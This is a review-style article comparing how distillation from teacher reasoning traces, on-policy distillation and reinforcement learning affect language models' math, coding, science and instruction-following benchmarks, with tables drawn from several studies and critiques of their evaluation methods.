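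Almost all of the improvement on hard math comes from the traces. The 14B student reaches 66.0% on AIME when trained on them, but it barely improves with the write-ups alone. The traces also account for most of the gain in programming and science. However, training on the write-ups gives both students better results on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. Students trained on the traces also fulfilled many more harmful requests than students trained on the write-ups.

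Training on the human solutions hurt performance almost everywhere. The 14B student's scores fell by 17 points in programming and 11 on IFEval, and it didn't even improve at math. Several earlier studies of SFT used NuminaMath, and Ren and colleagues warn that anyone who trains only on such data could wrongly conclude that SFT itself doesn't generalize.

The Ren study attributes the gap between the human solutions and the write-ups to quality, but the two sets also differ in who wrote them. A Qwen model produced the write-ups, so they may be easier for a Qwen student to predict than human prose, and that alone could make training on them less disruptive. InternLM2.5-20B isn't a Qwen model and shows a similar gap (52.6% against 39.1% on IFEval), so a shared model family can't fully explain the difference. Text from any language model may still be more predictable to other models than text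 from people.

Other work also suggests that the training data matters. According to Ren and colleagues, a 2026 workshop paper by Hou, Zhang and colleagues found that the measured gap between SFT and RL changes materially with the source and make-up of the SFT data. Ren's team also cites a 2026 paper by Li, Xi and colleagues, in which students learned to explore inefficiently even from correct traces if those traces kept branching into new attempts, while traces that converged on an answer transferred better.

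### What a number game can teach

In Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 9 and the target is 30. Adding them all gives 19, which is too small, and 6 × 9 − 4 gives 50, which is too large, but 4 × 9 − 6 works. A trace for a puzzle like this consists mostly of trying combinations, dropping them and checking the arithmetic, with hardly any mathematics beyond primary school.

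Yet training on these traces nearly tripled the 14B student's AIME score, to 41.7%, and added 11 points on graduate science questions. Both scores were higher than those from training on write-ups of real competition problems. Ren and colleagues infer that part of what transfers is procedure, namely breaking up a problem, abandoning an approach that isn't working and verifying the result. This is some of the strongest evidence that reasoning distillation can teach more than the subject matter of the training data.

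Training on Countdown traces didn't work for InternLM2.5-20B, whose AIME score went from 1.7% to 2.3%. The same student gained 15 points on AIME from math traces, so it could learn from long traces. The team's explanation is that Countdown teaches a way of searching but no mathematical knowledge, and a student must already know enough math for the searching to be useful. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the 14B Qwen model but starts out much weaker at math.

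Results from the study's appendix for four more students fit this explanation fairly well. Here all six are in order of their MATH-500 scores before training:

| Student | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after Countdown | IFEval, before | IFEval, after Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 35.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.7 | 83.6 | 49.0 | 41.4 |
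| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 83.8 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 87.6 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 91.5 | 64.2 | 61.3 |

The two models that started out weakest gained nothing in math, while the other four gained at least 10 points. IFEval scores fell for all six, so whatever the models learned about searching from Countdown did not help them follow instructions.

The math gains might instead reflect a habit the students already had. All four that improved are Qwen models, whose pretraining may have included plenty of step-by-step reasoning, and Countdown might have prompted them to use it. The speed of the change fits this explanation, since the 14B student's AIME score rose from 14.7% to 32.0% in the first 40 updates, half a pass through the puzzles. Training the same students on equally long traces that contain no searching would help test it. If they improved just as much, the benefit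 would come from writing at length before answering, and the search procedure would matter less.

### Smaller students

To test the effect of model size, the team trained four Qwen3 base models on the same math traces with the same eight-pass schedule. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
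| 1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| 14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The gains in math grew steadily with student size, but only the 14B student improved much in programming. The smallest student got slightly worse even at math. It did gain almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, so Ren and colleagues are wrong to describe its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark. Some of the low starting scores also reflect trouble with the answer format. The two smallest base models scored 14% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

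The 1.7B student failed mostly because it didn't finish its answers. Its AIME responses averaged about 30,000 tokens at the end of training, close to the limit. On one number theory problem, it repeated the same check of three numbers dozens of times until it reached the limit. It did better after training on the short write-ups, scoring 27.1% on GPQA Diamond and 40.6% on IFEval.

The team scored both students on eleven long traces from the training set, about 122,000 tokens, to see what the larger one had learned that the smaller one had not. The 14B student gave 89% of the tokens a higher probability than the smaller student did. The words for which its probability was most often much higher included "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The team concludes that the small student learns the local calculations but not when to reconsider or change course. This is plausible, but the team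 ranked words by how often the gap was large, without adjusting for how common each word is in the traces. A very common word will rank high even if the small student predicts it about as well as other words.

The four students also shared one learning rate and one schedule. Settings that suit the 14B model may not suit the 1.7B model, so small students might do better than the table shows if the recipe were tuned for them.

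### Why the same model scored 2.3% and 72.8%

The two studies trained the same base model on traces from the same teacher, but Huan and colleagues' student scored 2.3% on HaluEval, while Ren and colleagues' student scored 72.8%. Training time can't explain the gap, because Ren and colleagues' student scored 75.2% after one pass through the data in small batches and 76.0% after one pass in large batches.

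The base model is a better clue because neither team had trained it yet, so it should score the same in both studies. In the table, "2025" marks the scores from Huan and colleagues and "2026" those from Ren and colleagues. The 2026 student's scores are three-seed averages after 160 updates, the checkpoint closest to the 2025 student's roughly 140 updates.

| Benchmark | Base model, 2025 | Base model, 2026 | Long-trace student, 2025 | Long-trace student, 2026 |
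|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 41.8 | 55.9 | 51.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 37.5 | 21.9 | 48.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 64.2 | 42.3 | 61.7 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 73.1 |

In the later study, the untrained model scores 19 points higher on HaluEval and 17 points higher on MATH-500. Gaps that large must come mainly from differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

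Both teams ran HaluEval through the Language Model Evaluation Harness without worked examples. The 2026 prompt required a "Yes" or "No" answer, and the model could write up to 32,768 tokens. After one pass the later student used roughly a thousand tokens per question, so its verdict probably came after a lot of reasoning. A scoring program that allows only a short reply, or reads only the first words, would miss that verdict and count the answer as wrong. This would explain the score near zero, and also why the released Qwen3-14B scored so badly in the 2025 tests with its thinking mode on. This explanation is an inference, because the published settings for the 2025 run give no length limit for HaluEval.

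The rise to 72.8% on HaluEval also calls for some caution. The score had already reached 74.6% after 40 updates, when the student's IFEval score was still in a deep dip, and it didn't improve with further training. Training on Countdown traces brought it to 72.3%, and training on math write-ups brought it to 70.9%. Such different data is unlikely to teach a model equally well to spot false claims. The base model's HaluEval responses averaged over 5,000 tokens, so each kind of training more likely taught it to state a verdict and stop.

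Training time may explain part of the disagreement on IFEval. The two students in the table have similar scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond, which suggests that they had reached a similar stage of learning. At that stage, the later student was about 3 points below its base model on IFEval and the earlier one was 27 points below, so most of the gap needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that Ren and colleagues delete the reasoning trace before checking whether a response follows the instructions, while Huan and colleagues may have left it in.

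The results for students trained on short answers are harder to reconcile. In the 2025 experiment, such a student fell to 41.4% on IFEval. Ren and colleagues' student, trained on write-ups by the same teacher, scored 65.8% after one pass and at least 61% at every checkpoint they measured. It had no traces to delete and no deep dip to recover from, so neither explanation applies. The training texts differed somewhat, because the 2025 experiment used text from the teacher's non-thinking mode and Ren and colleagues used what it wrote after thinking. The prompt format may also matter, since Ren and colleagues kept it the same in training and testing. Running their released evaluation code on the 2025 students would settle much of this.

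### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base by RL on the same problems, using the same GRPO method as the 2025 experiment. They matched the batch size, the length limit and the 640 updates. They tried two rewards, only one of which could give a wrong answer credit for correct formatting.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | HaluEval |
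|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| RL, format credit for correct answers only | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| RL, format credit for all answers | 17.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

SFT did better on all the reasoning tests, and results on the other tests were mixed. The team does not claim that SFT is better in general. They did not match the number of generated tokens or the total computation, and they note that GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

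The two RL models also scored far lower on AIME 2024 than Huan and colleagues' RL model, which started from the same base model. They stayed below 20% after 640 updates, while that model reached 55.7% after 140 steps of several updates each. The comparison is therefore between a well-tuned form of SFT and RL that had barely learned any competition math. Both RL models still finished above the base model on all nine benchmarks in the comparison, which agrees with the earlier finding that RL on math does little damage in other domains.

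## When the teacher resembles the student

Qwen3-32B wrote most of the traces in both studies, and most of the students were also Qwen models. That pairing may have made the traces easier to learn from and less disruptive. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an October 2026 paper by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tests traces from the same teacher on a student from another family. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct model, on the same 40,000 math solutions. The table gives percentage scores before and after SFT.

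| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.7 | 80.9 → 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 63.0 | 25.9 → 31.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 → 56.1 | 38.1 → 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 61.8 | 69.3 → 49.6 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 → 36.4 | 39.2 → 34.3 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 66.7 | 76.5 → 67.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 → 18.8 | 30.5 → 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 → 11.9 | 24.4 → 6.9 |
| DELTA | 11.4 → 3.0 | 9.6 → 0.5 |
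| IFEval | 66.2 → 22.0 | 69.3 → 23.9 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 1.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 → 0.0 | 61.2 → 0.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 4.1 | 43.3 → 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 → 0.0 | 36.7 → 0.0 |

CodeContests and DELTA test programming, ToolUse tests whether a model can write a correctly formatted call to a software tool, and Science tests scientific knowledge. Both students also got worse on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside math, while Qwen got worse on ten and improved on four.

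The Berkeley team's explanation is that a Qwen teacher reasons more like a Qwen student, so imitating it disturbs less of what the student already does. However, the two students differ in other ways. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and started far ahead on CoQA, HaluEval and MC-TACO, so its scores had further to fall. It also learned very little math from the traces. Training lasted only 1.5 passes over the data, and Ren and colleagues found that scores outside math can dip early and recover later. A student whose own reasoning is less like the traces may need longer to recover. If so, the team tested Gemma at a worse point in training than Qwen.

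Several of the scores are also poor measures of ability. The HaluEval scores probably reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read, as with Huan and colleagues' students. The Berkeley team tested the SFT students with thinking on and capped responses at 4,096 tokens on ToolUse, Science and the refusal tests, so the cap may have cut off many traces before they reached an answer.

HeadQA and MC-TACO avoid this problem because the team scored them by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. After SFT, Qwen gained on both tests and Gemma lost on both. But MC-TACO scores moved in much the same way when the team trained both models by RL on math, rising 13.5 points for Qwen and falling 8.4 for Gemma. That training involved no teacher, so compatibility with a teacher can't explain those changes. ACPBench, the planning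 test, is better evidence that the traces themselves hurt Gemma, because Gemma lost 19.7 points there after SFT and only 4.3 after RL. Settling the question would require also training both students on traces from a Gemma teacher to see whether the pattern reverses.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

The Berkeley team also offers a theory of why the same training helps on some tasks and hurts on others. It treats reasoning as two steps. Given a problem $x$, the model first chooses a strategy $z$ from a fixed list, and then carries it out to reach an answer $y$:

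$$p(z, y \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The idea came from reading Qwen's answers before and after RL. The team sampled 16 answers per question from each model on 240 math, science and programming questions, and had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, group them by approach. RL reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used binary search in eight answers, nested loops in six and a third method in two, while all 16 answers after RL used binary search.

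In the theory, training on one problem changes the model's preferences on another to the extent that the model represents the two alike. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers by which the model represents problem $x$, the overlap between a new task $x'$ and a training problem $x_i$ is

$$c(x', x_i) = \frac{\phi(x') \cdot \phi(x_i)}{\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

Each strategy then gets a total. For RL, this is the sum of the overlaps of all the training problems that the strategy can solve. For SFT, the sum includes only the problems on which the teacher used the strategy. Once training has finished, only the strategies with the highest total remain on the new task. RL also keeps these strategies in their original proportions.

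For example, suppose that on a new task the model chooses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Both A and B solve every training problem and C solves none, but the teacher only ever shows B. Let every training problem have the same positive overlap with the new task. Under RL, A and B tie for the highest total and C drops out, so A ends up with 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B with 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Under SFT, B has the only positive total and takes everything. The chance of choosing the right strategy then depends on what the new task requires:

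| The new task needs | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

RL does best if the new task needs strategy A, SFT if it needs B, and the untrained model if it needs C. SFT can transfer better than RL when the teacher happens to demonstrate the strategy the new task needs. But SFT is also riskier, because it discards a working strategy if the teacher didn't use it. Even if the teacher used A on 40% of the training problems and B on the rest, the model would still use only B after SFT.

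These results hold only in the limit where training runs forever in tiny steps. They also assume that the representations $\phi$ never change, that the training problems don't overlap with each other (the proof extends to ones that are merely linearly independent), and that the model can learn the right answers to all of them. Reading the table as scores further assumes that the model carries out the right strategy without error, and that training doesn't change this on the new task. The RL column requires a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and this penalty must shrink towards zero without disappearing. Without it, RL settles on whichever working strategy the model favoured at the start, which here would probably be A alone. Huan and colleagues ran RL without the penalty, so by this theory their RL model should have narrowed too, but towards the strategy it already favoured instead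 of a teacher's.

The theory only partly explains the Gemma result. It allows two students to end up different after the same demonstrations, because they may represent the problems differently, but nobody has measured the overlaps in either model. It also doesn't imply that a familiar teacher is safer. In the example, SFT makes the student always choose B, whether it started out choosing B 30% of the time or 1%. The team grouped answers by approach only for the RL model, so there is no direct evidence that SFT narrowed the students to the teacher's strategies. Finally, the theory describes only where training ends, so it can't explain a dip that goes away with more training.

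### Having the teacher score the student's text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. If Huan and colleagues are right that training a model on its own text protects its other abilities, this method should do less harm than training the student to copy the teacher's traces.

Let $h_t$ be the problem together with everything the student has written before token $t$, and let $q$ be the teacher's distribution over next tokens. The objective is

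$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

where $y \sim p_\theta$ means that the student wrote the response. Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because the student's distribution comes first. SFT on a teacher's traces in effect minimises the divergence in the other direction. It penalises the student for finding the teacher's tokens unlikely, while the reverse version penalises it for writing tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. A student that could match its teacher perfectly would satisfy both. One that can't will spread itself thin under SFT, trying to cover everything the teacher might write, and under the reverse version will tend to stick to text that the teacher finds plausible.

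Computing the full divergence at every token is expensive, so in practice training uses only the token that the student actually wrote, $y_t$. Its signal is

$$a_t = \log q(y_t \mid h_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

If the student gave the token it chose a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal $a_t$ is log 3, or about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the signal is about −3.0, and training makes it less likely. The average of $-a_t$ over the student's choices equals the divergence in the objective. Every token gets its own signal, whereas RL with a checked answer gives one reward for the whole response.

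The student also practises recovering from its own mistakes, which it rarely does in SFT. If it writes "6 × 9 = 56" halfway through a solution, the teacher scores whatever comes next, and may well favour going back to check. But the student can also write text so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* reviews earlier work that found this problem, along with trouble when the two models tokenize text differently and a tendency for responses to grow longer without improving.

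The basic method comes from two earlier papers, on techniques called GKD and MiniLLM, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab presented it in 2025 as a practical recipe. Most later studies tested it only on the subject used in training. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Zhaoyi Li, Deyang Kong and colleagues varied the training problems, the tests and the teacher separately. Most of their students were the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so these students could already write long traces before the experiments. A run lasted up to 200 updates, each using 128 problems and four responses per problem.

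The objective doesn't check whether an answer is right, and the team found that it hardly matters whether the teacher can solve the training problems. They had each teacher try every problem in a large math collection four times, then built three sets of 25,000 problems: ones the teacher always solved, ones it never solved, and a random sample. Students trained on the three sets reached nearly the same average accuracy on six math benchmarks, for every teacher-student pair tested. Even training on grade-school word problems gave more than 80% of the gain from the random sample. The usual SFT recipe would have thrown away every trace for the unsolved problems. The team concludes that students learn the teacher's way of reasoning, not its answers. A teacher that fails four times may still get most of the intermediate steps right, which would be enough to make its token scores useful.

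### Teachers from the same checkpoint

The teacher's origin did matter. The team calls a pair same-origin if one model is a further-trained version of the other, or if both were trained from the same checkpoint. For example, JustRL-1.5B is a same-origin teacher for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student because another group made it by training that student further with RL on math. Two models from the same family can still be cross-origin. Qwen3-32B counts as cross-origin for a student built on Qwen3-8B-Base, and by this standard it would have been cross-origin for both students in the Berkeley experiment.

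The 7B student learned from two teachers in turn. The cross-origin teacher, Light-R1-14B, is clearly better at math than the same-origin Polaris-7B, but it produced a much weaker student. The training problems were all in English and fairly short. With Polaris-7B, the student came close to its teacher on English tests, on Chinese math problems, and on long chains of problems in which the answer to one problem feeds into the next. With Light-R1-14B, it barely improved on the chains.

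The same contrast appeared between subjects. Students with same-origin teachers improved about as much on LiveCodeBench after training on math prompts as on programming prompts, and approached the teacher's score in both cases. Training on programming, science or instruction-following prompts also improved their math. Students with cross-origin teachers improved consistently and substantially more at programming when they trained on programming prompts than on math prompts. A student trained from Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-32B as its teacher improved on all three kinds of math test but hardly at all on code.

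A same-origin teacher also passes on its weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than the student it came from, and using it to teach that student lowered the student's GPQA Diamond score with both science and math prompts. Nemotron-1.5B, another same-origin teacher, had learned science as well as math, and it raised the score with both kinds of prompt. So training the student on its own text didn't protect its science ability from a teacher that was worse at science.

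To find out why, the team compared the teacher's 16 most likely tokens with the student's at every step. Same-origin pairs agreed more from the start, and their agreement rose during training. Agreement between cross-origin pairs stayed flat or fell, although training minimised the same objective. The team infers that a same-origin teacher changes the student's behaviour overall, while a cross-origin teacher changes it mainly on the kind of text used in training.

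This fits the results, but the pairs differ in size as well as origin. A same-origin teacher is always the same size as its student, whereas the main cross-origin teachers were two to five times as large. A same-origin teacher is also the student plus some extra training, so copying it means reproducing a fairly small change to a network the student already shares. That change affected the teacher's answers in every subject, so it is less surprising that it carries over from math to code than that a wholly different model's ability would. Testing cross-origin teachers of the same size as their students would help separate the effect of origin from that of size.

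A student can inherit its teacher's balance of strengths even when the two don't share a checkpoint. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-8B into specialists in chemistry, physics or multilingual tasks by training it on questions and answers without worked reasoning. Each specialist then wrote traces for a student to copy by SFT. Specialists that had kept more of their general ability produced students that kept more of theirs, even when the student came from another model family. Across 27 comparisons, the rank correlation between specialist and student was 0.96. Rank correlation compares the order of the students with the order of their teachers and doesn't measure how close each student gets to its teacher, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that cross-origin transfer is weaker.

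### Several teachers at once

Developers often want one model that combines the skills of several specialists. They can send math prompts to a math teacher, science prompts to a science teacher and so on, while a single student learns from all the teachers. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* describes this as standard practice and cites the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two large open models. The approach relies on each teacher affecting mainly its own subject, which the results above make doubtful.

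The team tested it with JustRL-1.5B, which is stronger at math, and Nemotron-1.5B, which is much stronger at science and instruction following. The table shows the student's average on five math benchmarks when it had only one teacher and one kind of prompt. The student started at 8.8%.

| Teacher | Math prompts | Science and instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 15.8 | 14.9 |

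(The study lists identical scores for JustRL-1.5B itself and for the student it taught on math, so the 19.3% may be the teacher's own.)

The student learned more math from the better math teacher on non-math prompts than from the weaker one on math prompts. When the team used both teachers, the student's scores moved towards those of the teacher that handled more of the prompts. Giving JustRL a larger share lowered the student's scores on GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and IFEval, while giving Nemotron a larger share raised them, even when the team swapped the teachers' subjects. The team calls this a seesaw. It also happened when the team used the teachers one after the other. Nemotron first raised the student's GPQA score, and JustRL then brought it back to about where it had started.

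The trade-off was milder for math. With JustRL on math prompts and Nemotron on the rest, the student's math average stayed between 19.1% and 19.6% as the ratio of JustRL to Nemotron prompts went from 25:2 to 8:25. It fell to 17.4% only at 2:25. A developer could give most of the prompts to Nemotron, the science teacher, with almost no drop in the math average.

A teacher's origin can even reverse the expected effect of adding math prompts. In another test, the cross-origin Light-R1-14B taught the 7B student on math prompts, and the same-origin Polaris-7B taught it on science and instruction prompts. Increasing the share of math prompts made the student worse on all four math benchmarks. Polaris-7B is also very good at math, and the student was learning math from it through the science and instruction prompts. Each additional math prompt replaced some of that teaching with scores from Light-R1-14B,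 from which the student learned less.

### Small students and long traces

Work on ordinary SFT had already raised the idea that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama instruct models for two passes on solutions to 7,500 math problems. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores across five math benchmarks.

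| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. The Llama students followed the same pattern. The size of the teacher mattered less, and only students of up to 1.5 billion parameters did clearly better with the small teacher. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. As a remedy, they mixed one long trace with every four short solutions, which raised the 3B Qwen student to 45.9%, higher than with either kind of solution alone.

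Some of the differences are small enough to be luck. Each student answered each question once, and two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between long and short solutions for the 3B student. The pattern across sizes is more convincing than any single row. Li and colleagues also found that the gap is larger for base models and smaller for models that specialise in math, which suggests that the gap depends on what a student already knows as well as on its size.

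The finding has held up for short training on small datasets. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B got markedly worse after training on 8,000 to 16,000 long traces, while its responses grew longer, but warns that results from small datasets may not hold for larger ones. Long traces did work for DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had a much larger training set and started from a model that already specialised in math. Methods for narrowing the gap have also appeared, such as *MiCoTA* (2025), which uses traces of intermediate length and places a "teacher assistant" between the strong teacher and the small student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still cites the advantage of short solutions for small students as an established result, and adds that these students don't always gain from the strongest teacher.

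Most of this evidence comes from math tests, so it doesn't show whether small students can carry what they learn over to other subjects. An exception is Ren and colleagues' 1.7B student, which also did better on science questions and instruction following after training on short write-ups than after training on long traces.

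## From math traces to science questions and factual recall

Both controlled studies found that students trained only on math can get better at the graduate science questions in GPQA Diamond. Math traces contain almost no chemistry or biology, so it isn't obvious where the improvement comes from. On the question about two quantum states, for example, math traces could help a student with the calculation but wouldn't teach it that a state with a shorter lifetime has a less sharply defined energy.

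### 920 competition problems

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on only 920 reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one trace for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, and the student went through the set five times. The researchers skipped the usual filtering, so about one trace in seven ends in a wrong answer. They then compared the student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model using only RL, which the title calls zero-RL. Scores are in percent.

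| | Base model | Distilled | DAPO-32B (RL) | ORZ-32B (RL) | SimpleRL-32B (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition math) | 1.9 | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
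| MMLU-Pro | 52.3 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 69.5 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and math) | 76.9 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |

The distilled student did best on every test, but its lead was much smaller outside competition math. On AIME 2025 it scored almost 17 points more than ORZ-32B, while on GPQA Diamond the gap was 2.3 points, about four or five of the 198 questions.

Some of the comparison scores also understate what the models can do. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes responses less random, raised the base model's GPQA score from 34.9% to 41.1% without any training, while the student's score hardly changed. DAPO-32B was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, and in one printed response it correctly chooses option C but gives its final answer as 3.

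The RL models help to separate knowledge from reasoning. RL with checked answers gives a model no science text to learn from, yet SimpleRL-32B gained 17 points on MMLU-Pro and 13.5 on GPQA Diamond. Its GPQA responses averaged 823 tokens, compared with 565 for the base model and 10,237 for the distilled student, so it wasn't reasoning at length either. It probably got better at using what the base model already knew and at giving answers in the expected form. The distilled student gained 23 points on MMLU-Pro, about 6 more than SimpleRL-32B, so the long traces may account for only a small part of its gain on that benchmark.

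*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), by the same nine authors, is evidently the final version of this work. It appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, a collection of papers from a language-processing conference. The new title no longer compares distillation with RL, and the abstract calls the experiment a controlled case study, though it still reports that the student outperformed the RL models.

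### Which habits the student learned

Hu and colleagues compared the words that the models used on AIME 2024. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in the responses of the student and R1, but rare in those of the base model and the RL models. The team then had GPT-4o count how often the model in each response tried a different approach, and how often it noticed a possible error or reconsidered the plan. The student did both more often than the RL models.

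To test whether the student had learned more than vocabulary, the team blocked it from writing the words most typical of its responses. The table shows the effect on its scores and on the average number of times each habit appeared per response.

| Benchmark | Score | New approaches | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 → 50.3 | 7.9 → 4.4 | 7.6 → 4.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.9 → 38.0 | 8.4 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 4.8 |
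| HMMT 2025 | 34.6 → 26.4 | 9.3 → 4.8 | 8.0 → 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 → 56.0 | 7.6 → 4.4 | 6.9 → 4.4 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 → 91.7 | 5.4 → 2.8 | 5.8 → 3.5 |

(The study gives the unrestricted AIME 2025 score as 50.0% in one place and 52.9% in another.)

The student often worked around the block. In one response, it switched to Chinese whenever it changed course or questioned a result. Hu and colleagues conclude that it had learned the habits as well as the words. This seems right, since it kept much of its advantage over the base model.

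The habits seem to matter less for science than for math. They became about 40% less frequent on both GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, but the science score fell by only 4 points, while the math score fell by 15. This fits the idea that science questions depend more on what the model knows, although GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice format also limits the drop because a model can guess.

The evidence that these habits cause better answers is weaker. Models that used the habits more often scored higher, but the distilled student also wrote about twelve times as much as SimpleRL-32B on AIME 2024, so it had far more chances to use either one. The blocked words include very common ones, such as "but" and "me", so blocking them may have damaged the writing in other ways.

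### Long chains and short ones

Hu and colleagues trained their student only on long traces, so they couldn't tell whether shorter solutions would have worked as well. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching a model math:

- further pretraining on mathematical text
- SFT on questions and answers from science and engineering as well as math
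- SFT on short math solutions
- SFT on long math traces
- RL on math problems

For most of these they tested models that other groups had released.

They trained the short-solution models themselves, starting from Mistral-7B. They trained one version on general conversations alone and two others on mixtures of conversations and short math solutions. Both mixtures greatly improved the model's score on grade-school word problems, but each lowered its scores on six of eight other reasoning tests, mostly by less than three points. (The paper's text reports seven declines for one mixture and eight for the other, which doesn't match its published scores.) Further pretraining on math text improved DeepSeekMath's scores on six of the eight tests, but Rho-Math's on only four.

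Both long-trace models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. LIMO was trained on 817 math problems, and s1.1 on 1,000 problems that were mostly math, with a few on subjects such as law and logic. To isolate the effect of length, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the s1.1 solutions to an average of about 419 tokens and trained another student model on them.

| Benchmark | Before | LIMO, long | s1.1, long | s1.1, short |
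|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
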